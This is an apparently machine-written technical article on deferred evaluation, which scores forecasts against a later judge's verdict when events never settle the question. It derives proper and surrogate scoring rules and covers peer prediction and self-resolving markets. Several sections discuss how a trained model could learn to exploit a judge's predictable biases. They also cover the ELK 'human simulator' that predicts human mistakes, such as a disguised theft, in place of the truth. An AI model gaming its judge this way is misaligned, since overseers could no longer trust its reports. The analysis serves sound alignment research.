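# Scoring honest answers by a later, better-informed judge when the world never settles the question

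## Questions that never get an answer, and the idea of a later judge

Deferred evaluation is a way of rewarding answers to questions that events never settle. The reporter, the person or AI system that answers, is scored later, after the question goes to a judge who knows more than anyone does now. The reward formula then uses the judge's decision, the verdict, where it would otherwise use a fact. The judge may be a panel of experts, a single trusted evaluator or a more capable AI system. The idea grew out of forecasting, where people are usually scored on the probabilities they state, and it is relevant to AI because developers now train language models with the same kind of score.

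### Rewards that depend on an outcome

An outcome is a fact about the world that settles a question without anyone's opinion of the answer, such as an election result or the temperature at noon. Where a question has one, a short formula can make honesty the most profitable course. A proper scoring rule is a formula that pays a reporter most, on average, for stating the probability it actually holds. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A low Brier score is good, so the reward is its negative:

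reward = −(r − z)²

Here r is the report, z is the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), and the loss is (r − z)². Suppose a reporter thinks an event is 70% likely. If it reports 0.7, it loses 0.09 when the event happens and 0.49 when it does not, which averages 0.21 by its own probabilities. Its average loss would be 0.25 if it reported 0.9 or 0.5, and 0.30 if it reported 1. In general, a reporter who holds probability p expects to lose p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The report affects only the second term, which is zero only when r equals p. Some reasonable-looking formulas lack this property. If the loss were the plain distance |r − z|, the same reporter would expect to lose 0.42 by honestly reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 by reporting 1.

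The first term shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1, so a reporter who finds evidence good enough to justify 0.95 expects to lose less than 0.05. In *ALPHABET*, a study that trains a language model to research and forecast events, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split a forecaster's shortfall along these lines. The information gap comes from evidence the forecaster failed to find, and the reporting gap is the difference between the probability supported by the evidence it did find and the probability it stated. A proper rule penalizes both. The training procedure can still undermine the rule's incentive. A common method compares several attempts at the same question and divides the differences in reward by their spread, and Ye and colleagues show that this division can change which probability earns the most reward. In their tests, it made the stated probabilities worse, while the model's first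 choice was right about as often as before.

Rewards of this kind work on questions that have outcomes. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 32 billion parameters on 5,120 questions whose outcomes were already known, hiding from it everything published after the date of each forecast. On 293 human-written questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, its Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179. A model seven times its size scored 0.211 without this training.

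The argument for scoring forecasts by outcomes is that each outcome is determined from the event, independently of the forecast, so the model cannot raise its reward by making a forecast sound convincing. A language model that grades answers directly usually has the same information as the model that gave them, and its biases affect the reward.

Someone or something must still determine the outcome. Turtel and colleagues used a second language model, which searched later news reports and stayed fixed during training. Such judges make mistakes. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, estimate that their own automated system is about 95% accurate. Turtel and colleagues argue that the mistakes add only noise, because the second model never sees the forecasts. This is true of mistakes without a pattern, but if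 the second model tended to answer "no" whenever press coverage was thin, a reporter could learn to increase its reward by lowering its probabilities for obscure events. This is a predictable error, meaning one the reporter can foresee from what it knows when it answers, and hiding the forecast from the judge does not remove it.

### Five ways to go without an outcome

Counterfactual questions ask what would have happened. The founders of the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a group of researchers who volunteered to settle such questions by judgement, used an example to explain the group's purpose. In their example, a forecaster predicted in 2000 that by 2020 AI methods would be able to produce a superhuman player of the board game Othello that learned only by playing against itself. By 2020 the prediction looked sound, because DeepMind's program AlphaZero had mastered chess, shogi and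 Go in that way. But nobody in the example had bothered to build the Othello player, so on a strict reading the forecaster was wrong.

The strict wording also makes the forecast less useful. The point of asking was to learn how fast learning methods were improving, but a careful forecaster in 2000 would have spent little effort on that and most of it on who might care enough about Othello to build the player. It would be better to ask whether an experiment with the technology of 2020 and a stated budget would have produced the player. Othello is a mild case because somebody could still run that experiment, whereas nobody can rerun the 2020s to see what would have happened without a particular tax reform.

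Questions about the far future do get an outcome, but too late to reward the forecasters. One example is whether AI will have caused human extinction by 2100, where a "yes" would also mean that no forecasters were left alive to reward. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* treats this as a trade-off between rigour and relevance, because the questions that matter most to policy may take decades to resolve rigorously.

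People can know all the facts relevant to a definitional question and still disagree about what its words mean. Suppose someone does build the Othello player and, during training, gives it small extra rewards for holding a corner of the board. Enough help of this kind amounts to human knowledge of the game, so the program no longer learns from self-play alone. Observing the program further will not show how much help is enough.

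Evaluative questions are about how good something is, such as whether an argument is sound, how useful an essay was, or how plausible a research programme will look in three years. Many practical questions are both evaluative and counterfactual, as when a foundation wants to know how much good a grant did.

The last kind of question is about facts that stay hidden. For example, when a minister resigns "for family reasons", people may ask whether the head of government demanded it. The question has a definite answer, but the two or three people who know it may never tell.

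A later judge helps differently in each case. Archives may open and reveal why the minister left. Better theory or a cheap experiment may make the Othello question easy to answer. Extra knowledge helps much less with a disputed definition, because a judge in 2040 will choose a meaning much as a judge today would.

### What outcome-trained systems leave out

Researchers usually drop a question when they have neither an outcome nor a substitute for one. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains language models on events due to resolve the next day. At 8 p.m. each day, the model searches the web and states probabilities for a batch of questions, 500 in the published runs. At 8:30 the next evening, the system looks up the outcomes, computes the negative Brier score of each stored forecast and updates the model. A typical question is whether the highest temperature in Dallas on a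 given day will fall between 84 and 85°F.

Averaged over five days, 35.65% of the questions had no retrievable answer at the scheduled time, and the system discarded them. Some of these answers were probably just late, because a website had not yet published a result, and other questions may have concerned postponed or cancelled events, so the figure does not measure the share of questions that the world leaves open. Han and colleagues do not count either group, but they list the loss of late answers as a limitation of their method. A language model had already screened the candidate questions and removed any that public evidence could not settle, including those with no outcome even in principle.

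Other projects filter questions in similar ways. Turtel and colleagues threw out every example that their second model could not resolve with high confidence. Ye and colleagues trained on 1,028 resolved events from the prediction market Polymarket. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* cut its benchmark from 1,499 questions to 1,417 by removing those with ambiguous criteria, a risk of wrong resolution or timing problems. According to Bosse and colleagues, earlier attempts to write questions automatically relied on recurring data such as weather and stock prices, which narrows the range of questions before any filter is applied.

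Each of these choices makes sense for its purpose, since a wrong label rewards wrong answers. Together, though, they mean that a model is never rewarded for a good answer to the Othello question. It may still answer well if skill at weighing evidence carries over from questions about temperatures and elections. Han and colleagues found that training on yes-or-no questions also improved answers to multiple-choice and numerical ones, but every question in that test had an outcome. Testing whether the skill carries over to questions without outcomes requires some other standard for a good answer, which is what was missing in the first place.

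### Putting a verdict where the outcome would be

Deferred evaluation replaces the outcome z in the Brier formula with the later judge's verdict v, so the reward becomes −(r − v)². This supplies a standard for scoring answers to questions that the world never settles. A system like the one in *FutureWorld*, which stores forecasts and fills in the reward afterwards, could in principle store them until the judge gave a verdict.

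*Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems* (Gooen, 2018) describes an early version of this idea. Groups often want evaluations of projects, research papers or risk estimates, but thorough evaluations are expensive. People, and later AI systems, could predict what a thorough evaluation would conclude. If the evaluator then examines only some of the items, and nobody knows beforehand which ones, the predictors have a reason to be careful with all of them.

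How much more the judge needs to know than the forecasters is debatable. *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel* describes forecasters who predict what a trusted judge will say in ten years about the GDP that some policy added between 2020 and 2030. The organiser has to divide a budget between the forecasters and the judge. Forecasters are calibrated if about 70% of the claims they give a 70% probability are true, and likewise at every other level. If they are calibrated, fresh research by the judge will on average move the answer up as much as down, so for the forecasters it only adds risk. If so, the judge's main job is to check that the forecasts were calibrated, using roughly the information the forecasters had. The argument's weak point is that it assumes calibration, which is hard to check on questions that have no outcomes. A judge who knows more provides some protection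 against forecasters who are all wrong in the same direction.

Proposals for deferred evaluation take three main forms. The oldest and most familiar is the expert panel. For the Othello question, a panel of AI researchers would look at what AlphaZero achieved in other games and how much computing it needed, and vote on whether the methods of 2020 would have been enough. The forecaster of 2000 would be scored against that vote. Experts can consider factors that nobody thought to write into the question. But they tend to share the training and fashions of their field, and a forecaster may know those fashions well.

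Decomposition replaces one question that nobody can settle with several smaller ones that do get settled. Examples are whether a self-play program beat the strongest existing programs at Go before 2020, how much computing its training took, and whether the same code learned more than one game without changes. Each has an outcome, so a proper scoring rule can be applied to it. The judge must still make the linking judgement, the step from the settled smaller claims back to the original question, which here is whether success at those games would have carried over to Othello. That step has no outcome of its own, so decomposition reduces the judge's task without removing it.

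In the third form, a later AI system gives the verdict. Somebody today, human or machine, recommends a strategy. The parties agree that in ten years the most trusted AI evaluator then available will rate how good the strategy was, and forecasters today predict the rating. The parties could also agree to wait until an evaluator reaches a certain level of reliability, instead of setting a date. Such an evaluator could read far more than a panel could, and each verdict might cost very little. But nobody can inspect the evaluator when the parties make the agreement, because it does not exist yet.

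### Honest, true and judged true

A panel's verdict adds a third way for an answer to be right, besides being honest and being true. Suppose a reporter says it is 90% likely that the methods of 2020 would have produced the Othello player. The report is honest if the reporter does believe the probability is 90%. The claim is true if the methods would have sufficed, whatever anyone thinks, and it is judged true if the panel votes yes. Any of these can occur without the others. An honest reporter can be mistaken about Othello, a flatterer can assert something true without believing it, and a panel can vote for a falsehood. When Ye and colleagues write that proper scoring rules make "truthful reporting" optimal, they mean reporting the probability one actually holds. How close such reports come to the truth depends on the reporter's evidence and reasoning.

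A reporter scored against the outcome does best by stating its probability that the claim is true. If a judge's verdict replaces the outcome, the reporter does best by stating its probability that the judge will call the claim true. Suppose the reporter gives the Othello claim a probability of 0.9 but gives the panel only a 0.6 chance of voting yes, because several likely members distrust any inference from one game to another. A report of 0.9 then has an expected loss of 0.33, and a report of 0.6 has one of 0.24. The rule is still proper, but it now elicits an honest forecast of the vote instead of the reporter's belief about Othello. Whether deferred evaluation rewards truth or predicting a verdict depends on how often a reporter can see in advance where the judge will go wrong.

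## Theory: when a verdict can replace an outcome

As before, p is the probability the reporter holds, r is the probability it reports, and q is the probability the judge eventually gives. In every example below, the claim has a true answer z, even if nobody ever learns it. The reporter loses (r − q)² and tries to minimize its average loss. We can then calculate how much honesty adds to that loss under a given judge.

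### A judge who knows everything the reporter knows

In the most favourable case, the judge has all of the reporter's evidence as well as its own, and q is the correct probability given all of it. This is a strong form of calibration. From the judge's position, z equals 1 with probability q, so a report of r has an expected loss against the outcome of (r − q)² + q(1 − q). This is the earlier Brier formula with the judge's probability in place of the reporter's. Averaging over everything the judge might learn (E stands for the average) and rearranging gives

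E[(r − q)²] = E[(r − z)²] − E[q(1 − q)]

The left side is the reporter's loss when the verdict replaces the outcome. The first term on the right is the reporter's loss if the outcome were known, and the last term is the uncertainty that remains after the judge's verdict. The last term does not depend on the report, so the same report, p, minimises the loss against both the outcome and the verdict.

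Suppose the reporter's probability is 0.7, and it assigns a 60% chance to further evidence moving the judge to 0.9 and a 40% chance to it moving the judge to 0.4. The expected verdict is then 0.7, as it must be if the judge builds correctly on what the reporter knows. Under squared error, an honest report of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.21 against the outcome and 0.06 against the verdict. A report of 0.9 raises both losses by 0.04, to 0.25 and 0.10.

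The derivation treats r as a fixed number from the judge's point of view, which is valid only if the report would tell the judge nothing new about the claim. This is why the judge must already have the reporter's evidence. A weaker result holds for any judge whose verdict is not influenced by the report. The expected loss is then (r − m)² + Var(q), where m is the verdict the reporter expects on average and Var(q) is the variance of the verdicts around m. The best report is m, so honesty is optimal exactly when m equals p. Judges who read the report before deciding need separate treatment.

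*Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) calls any number that stands in for an outcome a proxy. A proxy is unbiased if its average equals the true probability, even if individual values are wrong. The paper proves that the quadratic rule, which is the Brier score turned into a reward, is strictly proper with a proxy if and only if the proxy is unbiased.

Many panels vote yes or no instead of giving a probability, and this can also change the best report. If the judge in the example votes yes whenever its probability is above one half, it will vote yes with a chance of 60%, so the best report falls from 0.7 to 0.6. A judge who learned nothing new would stay at 0.7 and be certain to vote yes, which makes the best report 1. Both judges reason perfectly, but rounding alone removes the incentive to report honestly. The organiser can avoid this by scoring against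 the judge's probability q, or by drawing the vote at random with probability q of a yes.

### Verdicts as a less noisy standard

Verdicts can even be better than outcomes for comparing forecasters. In the example, the outcome has a variance of 0.21 and the verdict only 0.06. Scoring with outcomes therefore takes 3.5 times as many questions as scoring with verdicts to distinguish, with the same reliability, an honest reporter from one who says 0.9. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews the use of scoring rules for both comparing forecasters and statistical estimation.

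Finance has long faced a version of this problem because nobody observes a day's true volatility, the variance of the distribution from which that day's price change was drawn. *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation* (Holzmann and Klar, 2022), which builds on work by Patton and by Hansen and Lunde, shows that a proxy leaves the ranking of any two forecasts unchanged, even if both are wrong, when its expected value given the forecasters' information equals that of the quantity it replaces. The paper simulates 1,000 daily forecasts from the correct model and from three simpler ones, and compares them using two proxies. Both proxies are right on average, but the sum of squared five-minute returns is less noisy than the squared daily return. With the squared daily return, the test statistics for the correct model's advantage were between 0.8 and 1.0, which is not statistically significant.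 With the sum of squared five-minute returns, they were between 3.5 and 4.0, which is significant at the 1% level.

This gives some support to the argument that a judge should learn little beyond what calibrated forecasters know, because each new fact makes the verdict noisier without changing the best report.

Witkowski and colleagues tested a proxy for outcomes, the average forecast pushed towards 0 or 1, so that an average of 0.70 became about 0.84. They used data on 426 forecasters and 98 questions from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament for the United States intelligence community, and tried to identify the better of two forecasters. With 30 questions, they estimate that proxy scores picked the right one 73% of the time and outcome scores 82% of the time. With four questions or fewer, the proxy did slightly better, presumably because it was less noisy. With more questions,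 it lost this advantage and its accuracy levelled off below that of outcome scores, which they take as a sign that the proxy was slightly biased.

Outcomes still affected the score indirectly, because the strength of the push towards 0 or 1 came from earlier seasons of the tournament, whose questions had outcomes. The forecasters also did not know about the proxy when they made their forecasts, so the test shows how well such a score identifies skill, but not how people would behave if it determined their pay.

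### A judge who lacks some of the reporter's evidence

Calibration alone does not make a judge safe to use. Suppose half of all claims of some kind are true, and the reporter has a test that is right 90% of the time. The test comes out positive, so the reporter gives the claim a probability of 0.9. The judge never sees this result. It has its own test, which is right 80% of the time and errs independently of the reporter's. The judge gives the claim a probability of 0.8 if its test is positive and 0.2 if it is negative. This judge is calibrated, because 80% of the claims to which it gives 0.8 are true.

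From the reporter's point of view, the judge's test will be positive with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The expected verdict is 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644, which is also the best report. An honest report of 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.135, nearly twice the 0.069 of the best report. If the judge also had the reporter's result, its verdict would be 0.973 or 0.692, depending on its own test. The expected verdict would then be 0.9, and an honest report would again be the best one.

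A more accurate test for the judge does not fully solve the problem. If the test is right 95% of the time, the judge is better informed than the reporter overall, but the reporter's best report is still only 0.824. To restore honesty, the judge has to know everything the reporter knows.

The missing evidence also distorts comparisons between reporters. A rival who has only the judge's 80% test would report the judge's exact probability and lose nothing. If outcomes were used for scoring, the rival would lose 0.16 on average and the honest reporter 0.09, so scoring by the verdict reverses their ranking. The missing evidence also weakens the incentive to investigate, because running the 90% test reduces a reporter's expected loss by 0.16 when outcomes settle the claims but by only 0.02 when this judge does.

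*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) describes the same effect in a game that pays two players for giving a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the other player probably cannot tell the species apart. Knowing the exact species earns nothing extra unless the other player, whose label sets the standard, knows it too.

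The danger grows with the reporter's ability. While its evidence is a subset of the judge's, it scores best by reporting honestly. Once it finds evidence that the judge never will, its best-scoring reports move towards what the less informed judge would say. In the example, a reporter who is certain that the claim is true scores best by reporting 0.68. An organiser watching the scores would see only improvement, because the lowest achievable loss falls from 0.09 for a reporter with no evidence to 0.069 for one with the 90% test and 0.058 for one that is certain.

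An organiser who knew how accurate the judge's test was could convert reports of 0.644 back to 0.9. This works only if the gap in knowledge is the same on every question, and in practice a reporter will know far more than its judge on some questions and no more on others. Waiting is a more general remedy. The condition compares what the reporter knows when it answers with what the judge knows when it decides, and private evidence often becomes public in between. A judge in 2036 may know far less than the AI systems of 2036 and still know everything a reporter knew in 2026.

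### A judge who makes mistakes

So far the judge has used its evidence correctly. Now suppose that it votes yes or no, and that it calls 20% of false claims true and 10% of true claims false. A reporter that thinks a claim has a 0.30 probability of being true expects a yes with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, so it expects to score best by reporting 0.41.

An organiser who knows these error rates can undo the damage exactly. Liu, Wang and Chen, in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, adapted a method for training machine-learning models on unreliable labels. Write e₁ for the share of true claims that the judge calls false, e₀ for the share of false claims that it calls true, and L(r, z) for the usual loss (r − z)². The surrogate loss is

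after a yes: [(1 − e₀) L(r, 1) − e₁ L(r, 0)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

after a no: [(1 − e₁) L(r, 0) − e₀ L(r, 1)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

Suppose the claim is true. The judge says yes with probability 1 − e₁ and no with probability e₁. Weighting the two lines by these probabilities and adding them cancels the L(r, 0) terms and leaves L(r, 1). For a false claim, the L(r, 1) terms cancel in the same way. The reporter's average loss is therefore the same as if the truth had come out. In the example, an honest report of 0.30 receives a loss of 0.547 after a yes and −0.024 after a no. Weighted by the probability of each verdict, these average 0.21, which is the expected loss against the outcome, and no other report has a lower expected loss.

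The correction divides by 1 − e₀ − e₁, which makes the rewards noisier. Here their variance is about 2.4 times what it would be with outcomes, and if both error rates were 40%, it would be about 30 times. When the two rates add up to 100%, the judge is as likely to say yes to a false claim as to a true one, so no correction is possible.

Liu and colleagues' theorem also requires that, once the truth of the claim is fixed, the judge's mistakes are independent of what the reporter knows. Suppose the judge is too generous to claims that sound plausible and too hard on claims that sound odd, and that half of the true claims and half of the false ones sound plausible. The average error rates are then the same as before. The table shows the best report for someone who believes a claim with probability 0.30 when the organiser corrects for these average rates.

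| Claim | False claims called true | True claims called false | Expected verdict | Best report under the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 35% | 5% | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Odd | 5% | 15% | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Any, if errors were constant | 20% | 10% | 0.41 | 0.30 |

The judge makes as many mistakes as before, but the reporter can now predict their likely direction. Under the same formula that restored honesty, the reporter now scores best by raising its report to 0.47 on plausible claims and lowering it to 0.13 on odd ones. An organiser who knew the pattern could use separate error rates for the two groups, which would return the best report to 0.30 in both.

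Now suppose that the pattern exists but the reporter cannot tell its direction. The judge will sit in ten years, and the reporter thinks it equally likely that the fashions of that time will favour plausible claims or odd ones. The reporter therefore expects a yes with probability 0.41, the average of 0.53 and 0.29, and the ordinary correction brings this back to 0.30. The judge will be just as biased, but this error does damage only when the reporter can predict it and the organiser has not corrected for it.

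This is a good argument for choosing a judge whose weaknesses nobody can study in advance. Witkowski and colleagues similarly argue that forecasters could exploit their slightly biased proxy only if they knew its bias, which they consider perhaps unlikely. That is reasonable for people who answer a few dozen questions, but a language model trained on thousands of verdicts could learn to exploit a bias that nobody had described. Training adjusts the model towards whatever earned a higher reward, and a judge's stable preference for plausible claims would affect the rewards.

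### Estimating error rates without outcomes

The correction needs the judge's error rates, and measuring them directly requires claims with known answers. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, instead estimate them from how often judges agree. Their method is a form of peer prediction, which pays reporters by comparing their answers with one another rather than with an outcome. Suppose that 60% of claims are true, and that several judges, whose mistakes are independent, each accept 20% of false claims and reject 10% of true ones. One judge will say yes 62% of the time, two will both say yes 50.2% of the time, and three will all say yes 44.06% of the time. Only one pair of error rates fits these figures if the organiser knows that more than half of the claims are true, even without knowing the exact share.

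The method fails if the judges share the preference for plausible claims. They then agree more often than independent judges with the same average accuracy, and the formula counts the extra agreement as accuracy. For the pattern in the table, Liu and Chen's formula for a known share of true claims puts both error rates at zero or slightly below. The version that also estimates that share comes closer, with 14% and 11%. But even the correct average error rates would leave the rewards distorted, because no single pair of averages can correct for both kinds of claim. AI judges trained on similar data may well share such mistakes.

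Scores of this family do contain information about forecasters' skill. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, used five of them, including the surrogate and proxy rules, to find the best forecasters in 14 sets of human forecasts without looking at any outcomes. For each event they averaged the forecasts of the top tenth of forecasters, or of the top ten if that was more people. These averages were consistently more accurate than four standard ways of combining the whole crowd's forecasts, and the choice among the five scores made no significant difference. As in the test of the proxy, the forecasts already existed, and the people who made them had no reason to anticipate the score.

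There is much less evidence that such rules make people more honest. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 of these mechanisms, found the support sparse and mostly weak, and advises against using them in science, policy or business yet. He blames their complexity, since people cannot respond to an incentive they do not understand. The surrogate loss, for example, is hard to explain to a volunteer because it depends on the judge's error rates and sometimes becomes a bonus. Machine learning removes this obstacle because a training algorithm adjusts a model according to its rewards without anyone having to explain the rule, but this means the algorithm will also respond to any flaw in the rule.

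### Whether the reporter would let the judge decide

Philosophers have asked when a person should adopt an expert's opinions. Under the best-known principle, Reflection, if I learned that the expert's probability for rain was 0.8, mine should become 0.8 too. A reporter who regards the judge this way would adopt any verdict it learned, so the average verdict it expects, m, equals its present belief, p, and honesty is optimal.

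*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) argues that Reflection is too strong. Many experts are modest, meaning they are not certain that their own opinions are the ones that deserve deference. Someone who learns exactly what a modest expert thinks knows which opinions are the expert's, but the expert is unsure of this. The two therefore cannot agree on everything, so nobody who thinks the expert might be modest can satisfy Reflection.

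A popular repair, New Reflection, is to adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning what its own opinions are. Dorst and colleagues show that this permits deference to an expert who is always wrong. In their example there are two possibilities, and the expert always gives 80% to the false one. The expert could work out the truth if it learned its own opinions, so deferring to it satisfies New Reflection. The example also shows a limit of unbiasedness. A reporter who is evenly split expects the verdict to average 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, so an honest report is optimal even though the verdict will certainly favor the false possibility. But if the reporter learns enough to be 90% sure of one possibility, its best report for that possibility drops to 0.26.

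Under their own proposal, called Value, deferring to an expert means preferring to base any decision on the expert's opinions instead of one's own. They prove that this is equivalent to expecting the expert to be more accurate on every reasonable measure of accuracy. The judge with the 95% test shows how demanding this is. A reporter with a belief of 0.9 expects that judge to be more accurate on one measure, with a Brier loss of 0.0475 against 0.09 for itself. But suppose a ticket costs 10 cents and pays a dollar if the claim is true. The reporter would buy it and expect to gain 80 cents. If it delegated the decision, it would expect to gain only about 77 cents, because the judge would buy the ticket only after a positive test. The reporter would rather decide for itself, because the judge might decide without good evidence that the judge never saw.

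For a single question, though, even full deference does not guarantee honest reports. Dorst and colleagues note that Value can hold without Reflection when the deference covers only certain questions. Suppose a cautious judge always finds the truth but gives a verdict of only 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. A reporter at 0.7 would let this judge make any decision that depended on the claim, because even with its caution the judge never chooses worse than the reporter would. But the expected verdict is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, so the reporter does best by reporting 0.66 instead of 0.7.

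An organiser therefore has to check separately whether the verdict is worth having (its value) and whether the reporter will be honest in predicting it (its unbiasedness). The cautious judge's verdict is valuable but slightly biased, which a simple rescaling would fix. A judge who announced yes or no at random, with the right frequency, would give the reporter perfect incentives, but the verdicts would be uninformative.

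### The reporter that simulates its judge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe what may happen when people train an AI system to answer questions about things they cannot see. In their example, an AI system controls the machinery of a vault that protects a diamond. It does this by predicting what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose sequences whose predicted pictures look good. Some sequences might leave the diamond in place, but others might let a thief take it and make the camera show a false picture of it. A system that correctly predicts the false picture must in some sense represent the tampering, so the developers add a component, called the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on human answers in situations simple enough for people to follow.

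Training could produce either of two very different reporters. The direct translator puts what the system represents about the vault into human terms. The human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the picture and the sequence of actions. If people make no mistakes in the training examples, the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss, so training does not favor the honest one. If people do make mistakes, the simulator reproduces them and has the lower loss.

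In the notation above, the translator reports p and the simulator reports m. The translator's expected loss is higher by (p − m)², which is never negative. This difference is the whole advantage of simulation, and it applies to any judge whose verdict the report does not influence. Christiano and colleagues look for training methods that work even in the worst case, so they reject a method if there is a plausible way for it to fail. Their argument shows only that training on human answers could produce a simulator, and they say it is not obvious which of the two it would produce.

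The advantage disappears if the judge knows everything the reporter knows and reasons correctly, because then m equals p. If this held for every question ever asked, it would not matter which reporter training had produced, since the simulator's answers would be the honest ones. But if it holds only for the training questions, the two reporters have equal losses in training and give different answers later, the first time a theft is disguised well enough to fool the judge.

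Deferring the verdict improves the answers only in proportion to the chance that the truth is discovered before the judge decides. Suppose the reporter thinks there is a 1% chance that the diamond is still there, while people who watch the recording would say 95%. If there is an even chance that someone will open the vault before the judge decides, the expected verdict is 0.48, and this is the best report. The chance of an inspection would have to exceed 90% to bring the best report below 0.10.

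The organiser can do better by scoring only the cases that someone has checked. Lehmann points out that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty when it has only some chance of applying, so beliefs about whether ten studies will replicate can be worth rewarding even if researchers may repeat just one of them. In the vault example, this would block the argument, because a reporter that predicted what people conclude from recordings would score very badly on every inspected theft. The choice of which vaults to open must not depend on how suspicious the recording looks, or the best-disguised thefts would go uninspected. The method also requires that someone can check the answer directly, which is impossible for a counterfactual or a disputed concept.

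Correcting for error rates works against a simple simulator when the errors are constant. In the earlier example, a reporter that copied the expected verdict of 0.41 would lose 0.012 more than one that honestly said 0.30. In the vault, however, the errors are far from constant. The judge says the diamond is there every time a theft is well disguised, so the verdict gives no information in those cases and the surrogate formula breaks down. An organiser who could identify those cases would not need the reporter. The deference test fails in them too, because a reporter that knew about the thief would never let a person watching the recording decide whether to call the police.

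Changes to the reward have run into similar trouble. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up to the report, discusses giving extra reward to reporters whose answers vary more. A simulator could earn that reward by randomly picking one of the situations that fit the recording and answering as if it were real. Where simulating a person is much simpler than translating, it remains simpler even with this random choice added.

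A judge who does not exist yet is harder to simulate than a person watching a screen. If the reporter cannot predict which kinds of claim the later judge will favour, those biases average out, and its best guide to the verdict is the truth, adjusted for a known rate of error. This protection weakens as the reporter sees more verdicts from judges of the same type. It also doesn't cover facts that the reporter knows but no later judge will recover. If all trace of the thief is gone before anyone looks, every judge will make the same mistake, and the reporter can predict it without knowing anything else about them.

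## Theory: judges who can be influenced and reporters who copy one another

The theory so far assumes that the report has no effect on the verdict. An organiser can ensure this by hiding the report from the judge, but the judge then loses any evidence the report contained. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) show that hiding the report and showing it both distort the reporter's incentives, and they design a payment scheme that keeps the distortion small.

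### Hiding the report or showing it

Instead of squared distance, they use the cross-entropy score. With r for the report and q for the judge's probability, as before, it is

score = q ln r + (1 − q) ln(1 − r)

For any fixed q, the score is highest when r equals q. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5 on some claim, and the reporter has a test. A positive result, which is rare, would justify 0.99, and a negative result justifies 0.49. The judge has almost no evidence of its own, so it adopts whatever probability the reporter gives. After a negative result, an honest report of 0.49 leads to a verdict of about 0.49 and a score of −0.69. If the reporter claims 0.99 instead, the verdict is about 0.99 and the score about −0.06. Each report agrees with the verdict it produces, but this rule gives a higher score for agreement near certainty. Under squared distance, both reports would receive almost no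 penalty, so the reporter would have little reason either to lie or to be honest.

Hiding the report from the judge prevents this but brings back the problem of a judge who lacks the reporter's evidence. The best report then moves towards the common prior, the probability that everyone held before seeing any private evidence.

Srinivasan and colleagues' Lemma 1 covers both cases. If p is the reporter's belief and the judge believes the report, the verdict that the reporter expects is

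m = p + μ(r − p) / (r(1 − r))

For each piece of evidence the judge might have, let a be the probability, according to the report, that the judge has it and the claim is true, and b the probability that the judge has it and the claim is false. Then μ is the sum of ab/(a + b) over all the possibilities, which equals the average of q(1 − q), the uncertainty that remains after the verdict. The fraction μ/(r(1 − r)) is therefore the share of the report's uncertainty that the judge's evidence does not remove, and a lie shifts the expected verdict by that share of the gap between r and p. An honest report has no gap, so m equals p. If the judge never sees the report, the common prior replaces r in the formula, and the shift is towards the prior.

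Both distortions shrink as the judge gains evidence that the reporter cannot see.

### A market that settles itself

Srinivasan and colleagues give the judge this evidence by letting others report after the reporter. Their scheme is a prediction market, in which participants earn money by improving a shared probability. Reporters arrive one at a time, and each combines all the earlier reports with private evidence to state a new probability. After every report the market closes with a small probability α, so nobody knows who will be last.

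The final report then serves as the verdict q. The last k reporters receive a flat fee, because too little evidence arrived after them to dilute a lie. Everyone else earns the amount by which their report improved on the one before it, r′:

payment = q ln(r/r′) + (1 − q) ln((1 − r)/(1 − r′))

Suppose the market starts at 0.5 and every reporter has an independent test that is right 80% of the time. The first two tests come out positive and the third negative, so honest reports move the probability to 0.80, then 0.94, then back to 0.80. If the market closes much later at 0.985, the first reporter earns 0.45, the second earns 0.14 and the third loses 0.14. The third reporter was honest but unlucky, so a cautious person might want a guaranteed payment before taking that risk.

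Apart from the flat fees, the organiser's total cost is limited because each payment starts where the previous one ended. If the market starts at 0.5, that total cannot exceed ln 2 (about 0.69) units, however many people take part. For the same reason, a reporter who arrives when the probability has almost settled can expect to earn very little.

### How much unseen evidence is enough

Theorem 1 limits the distortion when k later reporters have evidence that the reporter cannot see:

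|m − p| ≤ ¼ [(1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)] (1 − δ)ᵏ

The number 1 − δ measures how similar the evidence looks when the claim is true and when it is false. To calculate it, we multiply the probability of each possible piece of evidence if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false, take the square root, and add up the results. Useless evidence gives 1 and conclusive evidence gives 0. The value for the whole market is that of its least informative reporter. The other number, η, is the lowest probability of any piece of evidence under either answer, and it limits how much one reporter can know.

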